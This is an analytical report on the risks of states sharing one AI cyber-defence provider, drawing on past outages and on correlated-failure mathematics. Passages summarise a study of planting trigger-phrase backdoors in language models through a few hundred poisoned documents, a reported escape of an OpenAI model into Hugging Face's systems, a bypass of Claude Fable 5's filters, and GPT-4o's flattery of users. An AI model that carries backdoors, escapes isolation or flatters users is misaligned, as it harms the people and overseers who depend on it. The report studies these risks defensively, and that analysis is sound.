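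Ghafur and colleagues calculate that the lost activity would have been worth £35 million if WannaCry had infected every trust and affected each one equally. This is probably too low, because the health service coped partly by relying on hospitals that were still working. Five infected trusts had to send ambulances to other hospitals, which they could not have done if all the hospitals had failed together.

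WannaCry is a weaker argument against staged release than it first appears, because the victims had gone two months without installing the patch and had no plan to install it. A staged release that took a week would have patched every machine by late March, seven weeks before the attack. A provider that installs updates automatically, even with a few hours between rings, would protect machines much better than leaving each organisation to decide when to update, since some never do.

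### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP case is harder because the attackers were only days or hours behind the defenders. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The longest delay came before a fix was ready to release. A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, opening a new weakness or forcing changes on many outside developers. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that work stalled and restarted for months because the team decided by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix. The work became urgent only on 11 August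 2026, when the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could exploit the flaw. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions. States that wanted to approve updates jointly would be wise to use majority decisions from the start.

The fear of a bad fix was partly justified. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches completed an earlier, inadequate fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

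Nearly 100 vendors received the October fixes early to prepare their own packages for a joint release at 14:00 UTC. One of them, the American company Chainguard, published at 07:41. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other vendors had confirmed attacks and that anyone, not only customers, could download the fixed versions. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a successful attack. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sides with the foundation, because somebody is always probing and an embargo that ends whenever this happens would be useless.

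Later evidence partly supports both sides. Amazon recorded an attempt against one of its honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, as early as 17 October, and several more from 02:00 UTC on the day of the release. Attackers were therefore active before Chainguard published, but Amazon could not say whether any attempt would have succeeded on a real system. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects these and later reports, including Dream's discovery of a campaign that took control of 25 servers, some in a US government-affiliated environment. The damage was small for a language used on most of the world's websites. One explanation in the collection is that the attack must reach the same slot on a server twice, which is difficult on a busy site.

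In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. In hindsight it may have, since companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. But they had to decide before anyone knew how hard the attack was to carry out, and taking a site down for a few hours costs less than rebuilding it after a break-in.

Some servers will never get the fix. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports a scan of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive updates. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might stay unpatched. Releasing the fix six hours earlier or later therefore matters little for most servers, though it matters more for the few that a capable attacker wants to enter immediately.

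### Which state should receive updates first

Going first is a burden for a routine update, because the first state acts as a test subject for the rest, but an advantage for an urgent patch. A state may therefore want a different place in the release order depending on the update.

In part of its network, Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first and to the most critical groups more slowly. An alliance that did the same would test updates on its poorest or least important members. Those members would have good reason to object, since they also have the fewest technicians to repair a hospital's crashed computers.

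Taking a small share of machines from every state would be fairer. If the first ring needs 30,000 machines and the scheme has 20 members, each could contribute 1,500. The ring would then include every member's language settings and older equipment, making it much more likely to reveal a fault that affects only one country. Each state could choose machines it can do without for a day, as long as some of them resemble its essential ones. The provider should rotate the machines and keep the list secret, because an attacker who knew it could write an update that worked normally on those machines and caused harm elsewhere.

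Urgent patches need a different rule. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it closes, so a member state's intelligence service could use it to attack allies that are still waiting for the patch. AI makes the flaw easier to find. Lorenc said that Chainguard, after a tip that something was coming in PHP, found the flaw that night with its own tools, a frontier model and a basic prompt. When a flaw can be attacked from the internet, the rings should be hours apart at most, and the patch should reach machines in the same order in every state, rather than going out country by country.

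### What the providers have changed

CrowdStrike now releases rapid response content in stages. New instructions go through a small trial first, then to larger and larger groups of machines. After each stage, the company waits and studies reports from the machines. It can roll an instruction back at any stage. Customers can choose where and when they receive this content, which they couldn't do in July 2024. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

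Microsoft requires its antivirus partners to release updates gradually, whether or not they have had an outage of their own. The requirement doesn't cover a hosted AI service that a government reaches over the internet.

Cloudflare has made the most extensive changes, in a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" that it completed in 2026. A new system, Snapstone, packages changes to settings and data files so that they go out gradually, with automatic health checks and rollback. Cloudflare says this now happens "in most cases", so some changes presumably still go everywhere at once. If a server receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, the server either stops traffic or lets it through unprotected, depending on what engineers have chosen for each product. The bot filter that failed in November 2025 would now let traffic through. That is sensible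 for a shop's website, but a state might prefer to stop traffic, since an attacker who could make the filter fail could then get past it.

The programme also shows that staging can be quick. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' programs, often with several moving through the groups at once. Cloudflare also gave more engineers emergency access to 18 important internal services, because an outage of its own products could previously lock them out of the tools needed to fix it. More than 200 people practised using this access in April.

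One outage came from the programme itself. Some customers use their own internet addresses with Cloudflare, which announces to the rest of the internet where to find those addresses. Staff removed them by hand when a customer asked, and manual work was one of the risks the programme was meant to reduce. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that engineers wrote software to do the job automatically. The software was supposed to request a list of the address blocks awaiting deletion, but it left one value in the request blank, so the server returned all the blocks and the software started deleting them.

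It ran for 50 minutes and removed about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it. Cloudflare points out that the gradual pace saved the other customers. But this was not a staged release, because nothing checked for harm before the program moved on to the next block. At that speed it would have removed all of them in a little over three hours. Cloudflare noticed the problem because one of its own websites stopped working. (The company puts the length of the outage at six hours and seven minutes, although its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less.)

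Cloudflare's tests had covered a customer removing an address, but not a program removing one by itself, and the test data wasn't realistic enough to expose the mistake. Many customers could restore their addresses themselves, but engineers had to restore about 300 blocks of addresses because the program had also deleted their settings. The system that could have quickly restored a known good state was still being built. Cloudflare has since planned a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too widely. States that ask a provider to automate its releases should insist on a working rollback system and circuit breaker before the automation starts.

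## How an AI model can fail every user without crashing

Automatic rollback and circuit breakers need a sign that something has gone wrong. A crash is a clear sign, but a defensive AI that has become worse at its job may still answer every request on time and in the right format. It may simply report no attack when there is one. Something similar happened in November 2025, when Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero.

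### What an update can change

An update to an AI service may replace the model's weights, but the provider can also change the software and settings around them. Most services put instructions, called the system prompt, in front of each user's request, and filters block some requests and answers. An agent, an AI system that acts as well as answers, also has tools and permissions for tasks such as reading logs, cutting a machine off from the network or installing a patch. The provider can also adjust settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers. A state that runs the weights itself can control most of these, but a state that uses a hosted service often can't see them.

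Small changes around the model can noticeably damage its work. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the weights:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen.
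- On 26 March, it tried to help users resume their sessions faster by clearing the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step, so the agent went on working with less and less record of why it had done what it had done. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. A wider set of tests later showed that this line lowered the score of two models by 3% on one test.

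The bug of 26 March had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The line about shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked no different from usual.

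### Why health checks miss a worse model

The health checks in a staged release count faults that a computer can recognise without knowing the right answer, such as crashes, error messages and slow responses. To find out whether a model has become worse at detecting attacks, somebody has to test it on known attacks. On a live network, nobody has a list of which activity is an attack. A missed attack produces no report, and a model that misses more attacks raises fewer alarms, which may look like an improvement.

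Testing on known attacks helps, but an overall score can hide a serious gap. Suppose a provider tests each version of its model on 1,000 known attacks, and the current version catches 950, including all ten of one unusual kind. An update makes the model miss those ten, so the score falls to 940. Many AI models give different answers on different runs, and chance alone could typically move this score by up to seven (the square root of 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), so a fall of ten would worry few people. Listing the results by kind of attack would make this failure obvious, but it would not reveal failures on kinds that nobody had thought to include.

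Releasing the update to a small group first may not help either. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the data from those users.

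The trial worked as designed, but it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. A trial of defensive AI could go wrong in the same way. Tired analysts might well give high ratings to a version that raises fewer alarms, even though that fault makes it dangerous.

States can't easily write a quality standard into a contract because, as GAO found, there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI defends a network. GAO's policy options include checking the output of AI security tools both before and during use. Checks during use would at least give a state its own figures to compare from month to month.

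### An attack that every copy misses

The best-documented example of a shared blind spot comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order check each order with screening software to prevent people from buying the genes of a dangerous virus. Most of these tools look for similarity to sequences known to be dangerous. Not all of them are AI, but like any defence that learns from past threats, they can miss a new threat that doesn't resemble the old ones.

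In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues published a study of this weakness in *Science*. They used AI to design about 75,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, without physically making any, and ran the DNA codes for the variants through four screening tools.

*'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants, and that in some cases the tools caught no variants of the poison ricin. After most of the vendors updated their software, the average detection rate was 72%, and the tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. A later review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, reports 97% detection after the patch.

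The 72% and 97% figures probably cover different sets of variants. Many of the variants would not have folded into a working toxin, and the tools often failed to flag these, which lowers the average but does little harm. The 97% presumably covers the designs most likely to work. The rise from 23% to 72% is also misleading, because the 23% is for one weak tool and the 72% is an average of several.

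Schneier (2025), in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, quotes a report that two of the four tools did fairly well before the patch, one had mixed results and one let most of the variants through. If every DNA company in an alliance had used the weakest tool, the alliance would have had almost no protection against this method. But a mix of tools would not have helped much on its own, because a buyer refused by one company can try another until one with a weak tool accepts the order. Different tools protect an alliance only if each order has to pass several of them, or if the companies tell each other about the orders they refuse.

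The screening software worked as it always had, but it became less adequate as AI tools for designing proteins improved. No update caused the blind spot, so a provider could test every update perfectly and still leave all its users open to a new kind of attack.

Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist, thinks the number of people trying to misuse the technology may be close to zero. He is probably right that such people are rare, but Twist can only refer the orders it notices, so the number of referrals doesn't show whether anyone got past the screening.

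In July 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test by the same team, which gave short pieces of the redesigned sequences to the same four tools, in their versions from the end of the first study. Two tools detected the pieces reliably without further changes. A third missed many, and the fourth raised too many false alarms about harmless sequences, though newer versions of both did better. On a scale from −1 (every sequence sorted wrongly) to 1 (every sequence sorted correctly), the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on some of the shortest pieces, so a DNA company's protection still depended on which tool it chose.

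They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that today's design tools may not be able to keep a protein working while getting it past the updated screening. They expect this to change. For the long term, they propose software that predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known ones, but nobody has a version ready for daily use.

### A wrong action on thousands of machines

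A false alarm from a defensive system can also do harm. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update meant to detect a new threat to Windows XP. The update made McAfee's scanner flag svchost.exe, a core part of Windows, as malware. Microsoft (2010) warned customers that machines on which McAfee had quarantined the file would restart repeatedly. Prince (2010), in *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*, reports that emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away all but trauma patients, and that the state police in Kentucky also had problems.

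McAfee said that less than half of one per cent of its business customers were affected, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. Outsiders guessed that up to 300,000 machines were affected. That is half of one per cent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed to protect, so the figure may have been calculated from McAfee's percentage. One security executive estimated that each machine needed half an hour of manual work, which would mean 150,000 hours to repair 300,000 machines. Many customers were unaffected because the fault depended on a scanning option that was off by default. McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing process for letting the file through.

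The scanner had not crashed. It found and removed what the file specified, and it caused damage because it had permission to act on a wrong judgement. An AI agent with permission to isolate machines could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose an ordinary Windows update changes how a system program behaves, and the latest version of the agent wrongly classifies the change as an intrusion. Every state in the scheme installs the Windows update that week, and in each of them the agent cuts healthy machines off from the network. Its reports would list these disconnections as thousands of successfully contained attacks.

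Two agent failures in 2026 resembled this kind of failure. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) recounts how, in July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. The Claude Code bug was much milder, but it came from an ordinary update, and the agent kept working while losing the record of its own reasons. Neither agent was guarding a network, but the Hugging Face breach shows that an agent can reach systems its developers never meant it to touch, and the Claude Code bug shows that an update can make an agent's decisions worse without stopping it from acting.

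GAO lists human approval for an AI system's most consequential actions as one policy option. Suppose a state has a million machines and its agent wrongly isolates one in 10,000 of them each day. Technicians can deal with those 100 mistakes. If a bad update raises the error rate to one in 50, the agent isolates 20,000 healthy machines a day, and requiring approval after the first 500 would prevent most of the damage. But approval takes time, and NotPetya went through Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes. An agent that had to stop at 500 machines and wait for an official to answer the phone would be too slow to contain an attack like that.

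A better rule would probably depend on the action and the system it affects. Isolating an office laptop by mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, so the agent could do it without approval. Cutting off a hospital's records or patching a power station's controls may do more harm and be harder to undo, so a person should approve it first, even if that takes several minutes.

### Poisoned training data

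The mistakes described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also try to plant a weakness in a model. A model learns from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents to compromise a large model as a small one. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). They added a small number of poisoned documents to the training text to teach the models to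 produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the total. This held for a different hidden behaviour, switching from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Models poisoned during fine-tuning did about as well on standard tests as clean ones.

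This result falls well short of showing that an attacker could hide a weakness in a state's defences. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as ignoring one particular intruder, would take more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a real product goes through, and they describe earlier research on this as inconclusive. Their models were small by the standards of 2026. But the study does show that a large training set does not by itself protect a model from poisoning.

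If an attacker did plant a backdoor, ordinary testing would be unlikely to find it. Suppose the model ignores any program that contains a certain string of ten letters and digits. There are 36¹⁰ such strings, about 3.7 million billion, and a tester checking a million a second would need more than a century to try them all. Strings that are nearly right give no hint either. When Souly and colleagues gave some of their poisoned models a phrase that resembled the real trigger, the models behaved normally.

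With ordinary software, a suspicious customer can ask to see the source code. A programmer can usually work out what each line is for, and comparing two versions shows exactly which lines have changed. An AI model's weights are billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Training adjusted them little by little, and the model's behavior depends on very many of them together. Comparing two versions may show that nearly all the numbers have changed slightly, but a reviewer can learn almost nothing from this about how the model will behave. Researchers can find some backdoors by examining a model's internals, but their methods are far less dependable than reading code.

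Signatures and public logs can reveal that somebody swapped the weights after training, but they can't help against poisoned data, because the provider would sign the poisoned model in good faith. Providers have to prevent poisoning earlier, by controlling who can add to the training data and recording where it came from. This is easier for the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning than for text from the whole web, which several providers may share.

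### When the provider changes the rules

A model can also become less useful to a defender because its provider decides it should refuse more requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's filters already sent queries on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model. It returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity filter.

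Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed the original filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

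Anthropic has said openly that it sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, because a wide margin makes it harder for a dangerous request to get through. It made the margin for Fable 5 wider than for any earlier model. This is reasonable for a product that anyone can buy, but it is awkward for defenders, because finding a flaw in order to fix it looks much like finding one in order to exploit it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model's return, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions.

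Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request and passed it to the weaker model, but a program that scans 10,000 files overnight will ignore the notice unless somebody has written code to look for it. If the weaker model then missed a flaw in one of the files, the morning's report would list that file as clean. The new filter posed less risk to vetted partners with access to Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, than to a small city or hospital that used the ordinary product.

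A refusal is easier to notice than a missed attack, but it can come at a bad moment. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's escaped model, its usual cloud-based model refused to help with the forensic work. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bianco, who works for Cisco's Talos group, says this delayed the company's response, and he advises organisations to track how often their models refuse. A state could do this at little cost by sending the provider's model the same few hundred routine defensive requests every morning. A jump in refusals would show that the rules had changed, so the state could find out before an emergency.

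### Fixing a fault for everyone at once

One counterargument is that a central provider can spread a correction as quickly as a fault. If twenty states each had their own model, each would have to find and fix the same weakness separately, and the poorer ones might never do so. The record of the last two years offers considerable support for this argument.

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Who noticed |
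|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24–25 April 2025 | Within about five days | Users, and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | After 34 days | Users |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | After 15 days | Users |
| Claude Code's answers were too short | 16 April 2026 | After 4 days | Anthropic's wider tests |
| Fable 5 blocked harmless biology questions | 9 June 2026 | Mostly, after 59 days | Anthropic, which expected it, and users |
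| DNA screening missed redesigned toxins | Unknown | Mostly, after ten months' work | Researchers looking for it |

OpenAI softened the worst of GPT-4o's behaviour on a Sunday night by changing the system prompt, then restored the old version for everyone over about 24 hours. Users didn't have to install anything. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a single update to Fable 5's filters in August 2026 cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% across the company's products. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so the update helped doctors and students more than it would help a government laboratory tracking an outbreak. Anthropic has a separate programme for vetted life scientists.

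But users could see most of the faults in the hosted services, such as a program flattering them or losing track of a task. A state whose defensive AI misses an intruder may not find out until much later, if ever. The DNA study is the table's only example of a defence that silently missed threats, and the failure came to light because researchers set out to fool the defence.

The DNA study is also weaker evidence for a single provider than it may seem. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz describes a group from different organisations that met for months and then distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world. Several competing vendors did this together, without any of them controlling the others. They were slower than OpenAI, though they had a harder problem, and one of the four tools was not updated. Some DNA companies still don't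 screen orders at all, so a better tool makes no difference to them.

Quick correction therefore depends on somebody looking for faults that users can't see. States that share a provider could do part of this themselves if each kept its own collection of test attacks and tried them on every new version. A hosted service may change without a new version number, so they could also repeat the tests there at irregular intervals. They should keep the attacks secret, because a provider that knew them could train its model to pass the test without making it better at anything else. The provider of a hosted service receives every attack that a state tries, so the states would need people who can keep writing new ones.

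## Comparing no shared provider, one and several

States that share a provider share both its faults and its corrections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each occurs and how much difference it makes. Nobody has good figures for this, because no group of states has shared a defensive AI for long, but a worked example using only invented numbers can still show which figures matter most.

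### Twenty states, alone and with one provider

Suppose twenty states run their own defences. Each has a 10% chance of a severe failure in any year, such as an attack that shuts down its hospitals for several days. The failures are independent, so a failure in one state doesn't change the chance of failure in another. On average, two states fail each year. The chance that all twenty fail in the same year is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, and the chance that ten or more fail is about one in 140,000.

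The states then adopt one provider's service. It cuts each state's own risk from 10% to 4%, but there is also a 1% chance each year that the provider fails and takes all twenty states down with it. A state now fails if the provider does, or if the provider holds up and the state's own defences fail anyway:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0496

The risk to each state has roughly halved, and the average number of failures has dropped from 2 to about 0.99, but the chance of a joint failure has risen from almost zero to about 1%.

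The provider could be much less reliable than this before the average state lost by joining. If *c* is the yearly chance that the provider causes every state to fail at once, a state breaks even when *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.04 = 0.10, which gives *c* = 0.06/0.96, or 6.25%. That is one joint failure every 16 years on average.

States can't easily tell from a good record that a provider's risk of causing a joint failure is below 6.25% a year. At that risk, they would still have about an even chance of getting through ten years without a joint failure. They would need 47 clean years to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence, so they would have to judge the provider mostly by how it builds and releases its updates.

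The break-even point also differs between states. Suppose the service cuts every member's own risk by 60%, as in the example. A state with excellent defences might start with a risk of 1%. The service would lower that to 0.4%, but the provider's own 1% risk would bring the total to about 1.4%, so this state would be safer alone. With these numbers, joining makes a state safer only if its own risk was above about 1.7%. The strongest states therefore have a selfish reason to stay out, and the others might be glad if they did, since some states would still have working defences after a joint failure.

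### How bad a joint failure would have to be

Twenty failures give the same average whether they happen on one day or are spread over ten years. But a state whose systems fail alone can borrow technicians from its neighbours and send patients across the border, which it cannot do if its neighbours' systems have failed too.

Suppose each failure does *w* times as much harm when all twenty happen together. Without a provider, the expected harm is 2, counting each separate failure as 1. With the provider, separate failures contribute 0.99 × 20 × 0.04, or about 0.79, and joint failures contribute 0.01 × 20 × *w*, or 0.2*w*. The two totals are equal when *w* is about 6, so the states would do better without the provider only if a joint failure did more harm than about 120 separate ones.

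This threshold is very sensitive to the provider's reliability. It is 0.06/*c* + 0.04, which is about 60 for a provider with a 0.1% yearly risk but only about 2 for one with a 3% risk.

A threshold of six would be hard to reach in an outage that leaves data intact, like CrowdStrike's. Repairs would take longer because every state would want the same technicians, but probably not six times longer. If an enemy switched off an alliance's defences on the morning of an invasion, the damage could easily pass the threshold, since the states might lose the war.

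The threshold also assumes that the harms from separate failures simply add up, although two states that fail in the same year may already compete for help. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of states that fail in a year, so that ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one, the expected harm is 5.8 without the provider and 5.4 with it, so the provider still reduces expected harm, but only slightly.

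### Splitting the states between two providers

Now suppose ten states use one provider and ten use another, and each provider has a 1% yearly risk of failing. If the providers fail independently, each state's risk is still 4.96% and the average is still 0.99 failures a year. The chance that both providers fail and affect all twenty states is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, down from 1% with a single provider. But the chance that at least one provider fails, affecting ten or more states, is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, up from 1%.

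A second provider helps greatly if a catastrophe requires every state to fail. When one provider fails, the ten states using the other can help, and the chance that no state can help is a hundred times smaller than with one provider. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm drops from 5.4 to 3.6. But if losing ten states is already a catastrophe, perhaps because they include the ones with the main ports, the second provider doubles the risk. The alliance could reduce this problem by splitting each country's power companies and hospitals between the providers, so that one provider's failure would leave every state with half its defences.

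Two providers are also worse than one if a breach of either endangers everybody. A worm sent through one provider's update channel may spread to the other's customers, as NotPetya spread to machines that had never run M.E.Doc. A pathogen that gets past one company's screening can likewise infect people in states that use the other. Each extra provider is therefore another way in, and with five providers, the chance that at least one fails is almost 5%.

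However, a worm may not need a provider, because it can start from any badly defended state. The chance that at least one of the twenty states fails in a year is 88% when they defend themselves, 56% with one provider and 57% with two. If any state's failure can spread, getting every state a decent defence matters far more than choosing between one provider and two.

Each state could also run both services on all its machines. This helps against missed attacks, because both services would have to miss the same one. But it increases the risk from harmful updates, because either provider could then take down all twenty states, and the chance of a joint failure rises to about 2%. It would be safer to give the second service copies of the logs but no power to change anything. It could still raise the alarm, and a faulty update to it couldn't stop the hospitals' computers.

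(These figures count failures in the same year, which may be months apart. If each provider's failure lasted ten days, two independent failures in one year would overlap only about 5% of the time. A shared cause is more dangerous partly because it makes them fail in the same week.)

### When the two providers share a cause

The 0.01% depends entirely on the assumption that the two providers fail independently. Engineers who design backup systems for reactors rarely assume this. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple alternative called the beta-factor model. It divides a component's total chance of failure, *Q*, into two parts:

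*Q* = (1 − *β*)*Q* + *βQ*

The part *βQ* comes from causes that make every component in the group fail at once. The rest, (1 − *β*)*Q*, comes from causes that affect one component at a time.

Suppose *β* is 20%. Each provider's 1% chance of failure then consists of a 0.2% chance of a shared failure and a 0.8% chance of a separate one. The probability that both providers fail is about 0.002 + 0.008², or 0.21%. This is about twenty times the probability for two independent providers, and about a fifth of the probability for a single provider. Nearly all of it comes from shared failures, so even if each provider's separate failures were ten times rarer, the probability that both fail would still be about 0.2%.

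| In one year | No provider | One provider | Two, independent | Two, with *β* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of states that fail | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance that all twenty fail | Negligible | 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 0.0007% | 1% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 88% | 56% | 57% | 57% |

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause affects the whole group, so a third provider would hardly lower the chance of a joint failure. But a flaw in a component that two companies use may not affect a third. For its own work, NRC prefers a more detailed model, with separate probabilities for two components failing together, three failing together and so on. The detailed model needs records of many failures, which don't exist for AI providers, and the handbook accepts the beta-factor model where data are scarce.

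Two providers can also fail together because the same attacker targets both. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a hostile state makes a serious attempt to break into both providers, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Each provider's yearly risk is then 1%, as before, but the chance that the attacker breaches both is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. That is ten times the figure for independent failures, even if the providers share no code, staff or suppliers. An attacker who gets into both can also strike on the same day.

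### What the share is for valves and generators

The best field measurements of *β* come from machinery. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff. They recommended values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The industry had been assuming 5% to 7%, the values in its handbook, so its backups were probably less reliable than it had calculated. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment.

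Those components were often the same model, in the same weather, with the same maintenance crew. Components that are more separate seem to share fewer failures. NRC reports that only about 10% of 341 common-cause failures in American nuclear plants between 1989 and 2021 involved similar components in different reactor units. The count is preliminary and may miss some of these, because the database records failures by unit. The 10% is also a share of common-cause failures, not of all failures, so it can't be used as an estimate of *β*. Still, it suggests that two providers with separate staff and systems would share fewer failures than two pumps in the same building.

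Unlike machinery, software doesn't wear out. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so the interesting cases are programs that different people wrote.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

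Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight of them failed at once. Students had made some of the same mistakes, even at different universities. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers.

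The published counts from Knight and Leveson's experiment are encouraging, though many people remember it as proof that diversity doesn't work. The average program failed about 700 of the million tests, and two programs picked at random failed on the same test about 13 times. That is about 36 times more often than independence predicts, but 54 times less often than a single program failed. In the beta-factor model, *β* was only about 2%. Knight and Leveson warned against concluding that the method was useless, and pointed out that they had tested only one small problem.

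Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, summarise a theory by Eckhardt and Lee that explains such results. Programs that share no code can still fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of attacks are hard to detect, and each of two security products misses half of these at random and none of the others. Each product then misses 0.5% of all attacks. If the misses were independent across all attacks, both products would miss the same 0.0025%. Instead, they both miss a quarter of the hard attacks, which is 0.25% of all attacks, or a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Miller later showed that if teams are forced to use different methods, their programs could fail together less often than this, and even less often than if their failures were independent, provided one method works well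 on inputs that are hard for the other.

AI now writes much of the world's code, so providers that employ different people may still get their programs from the same few models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

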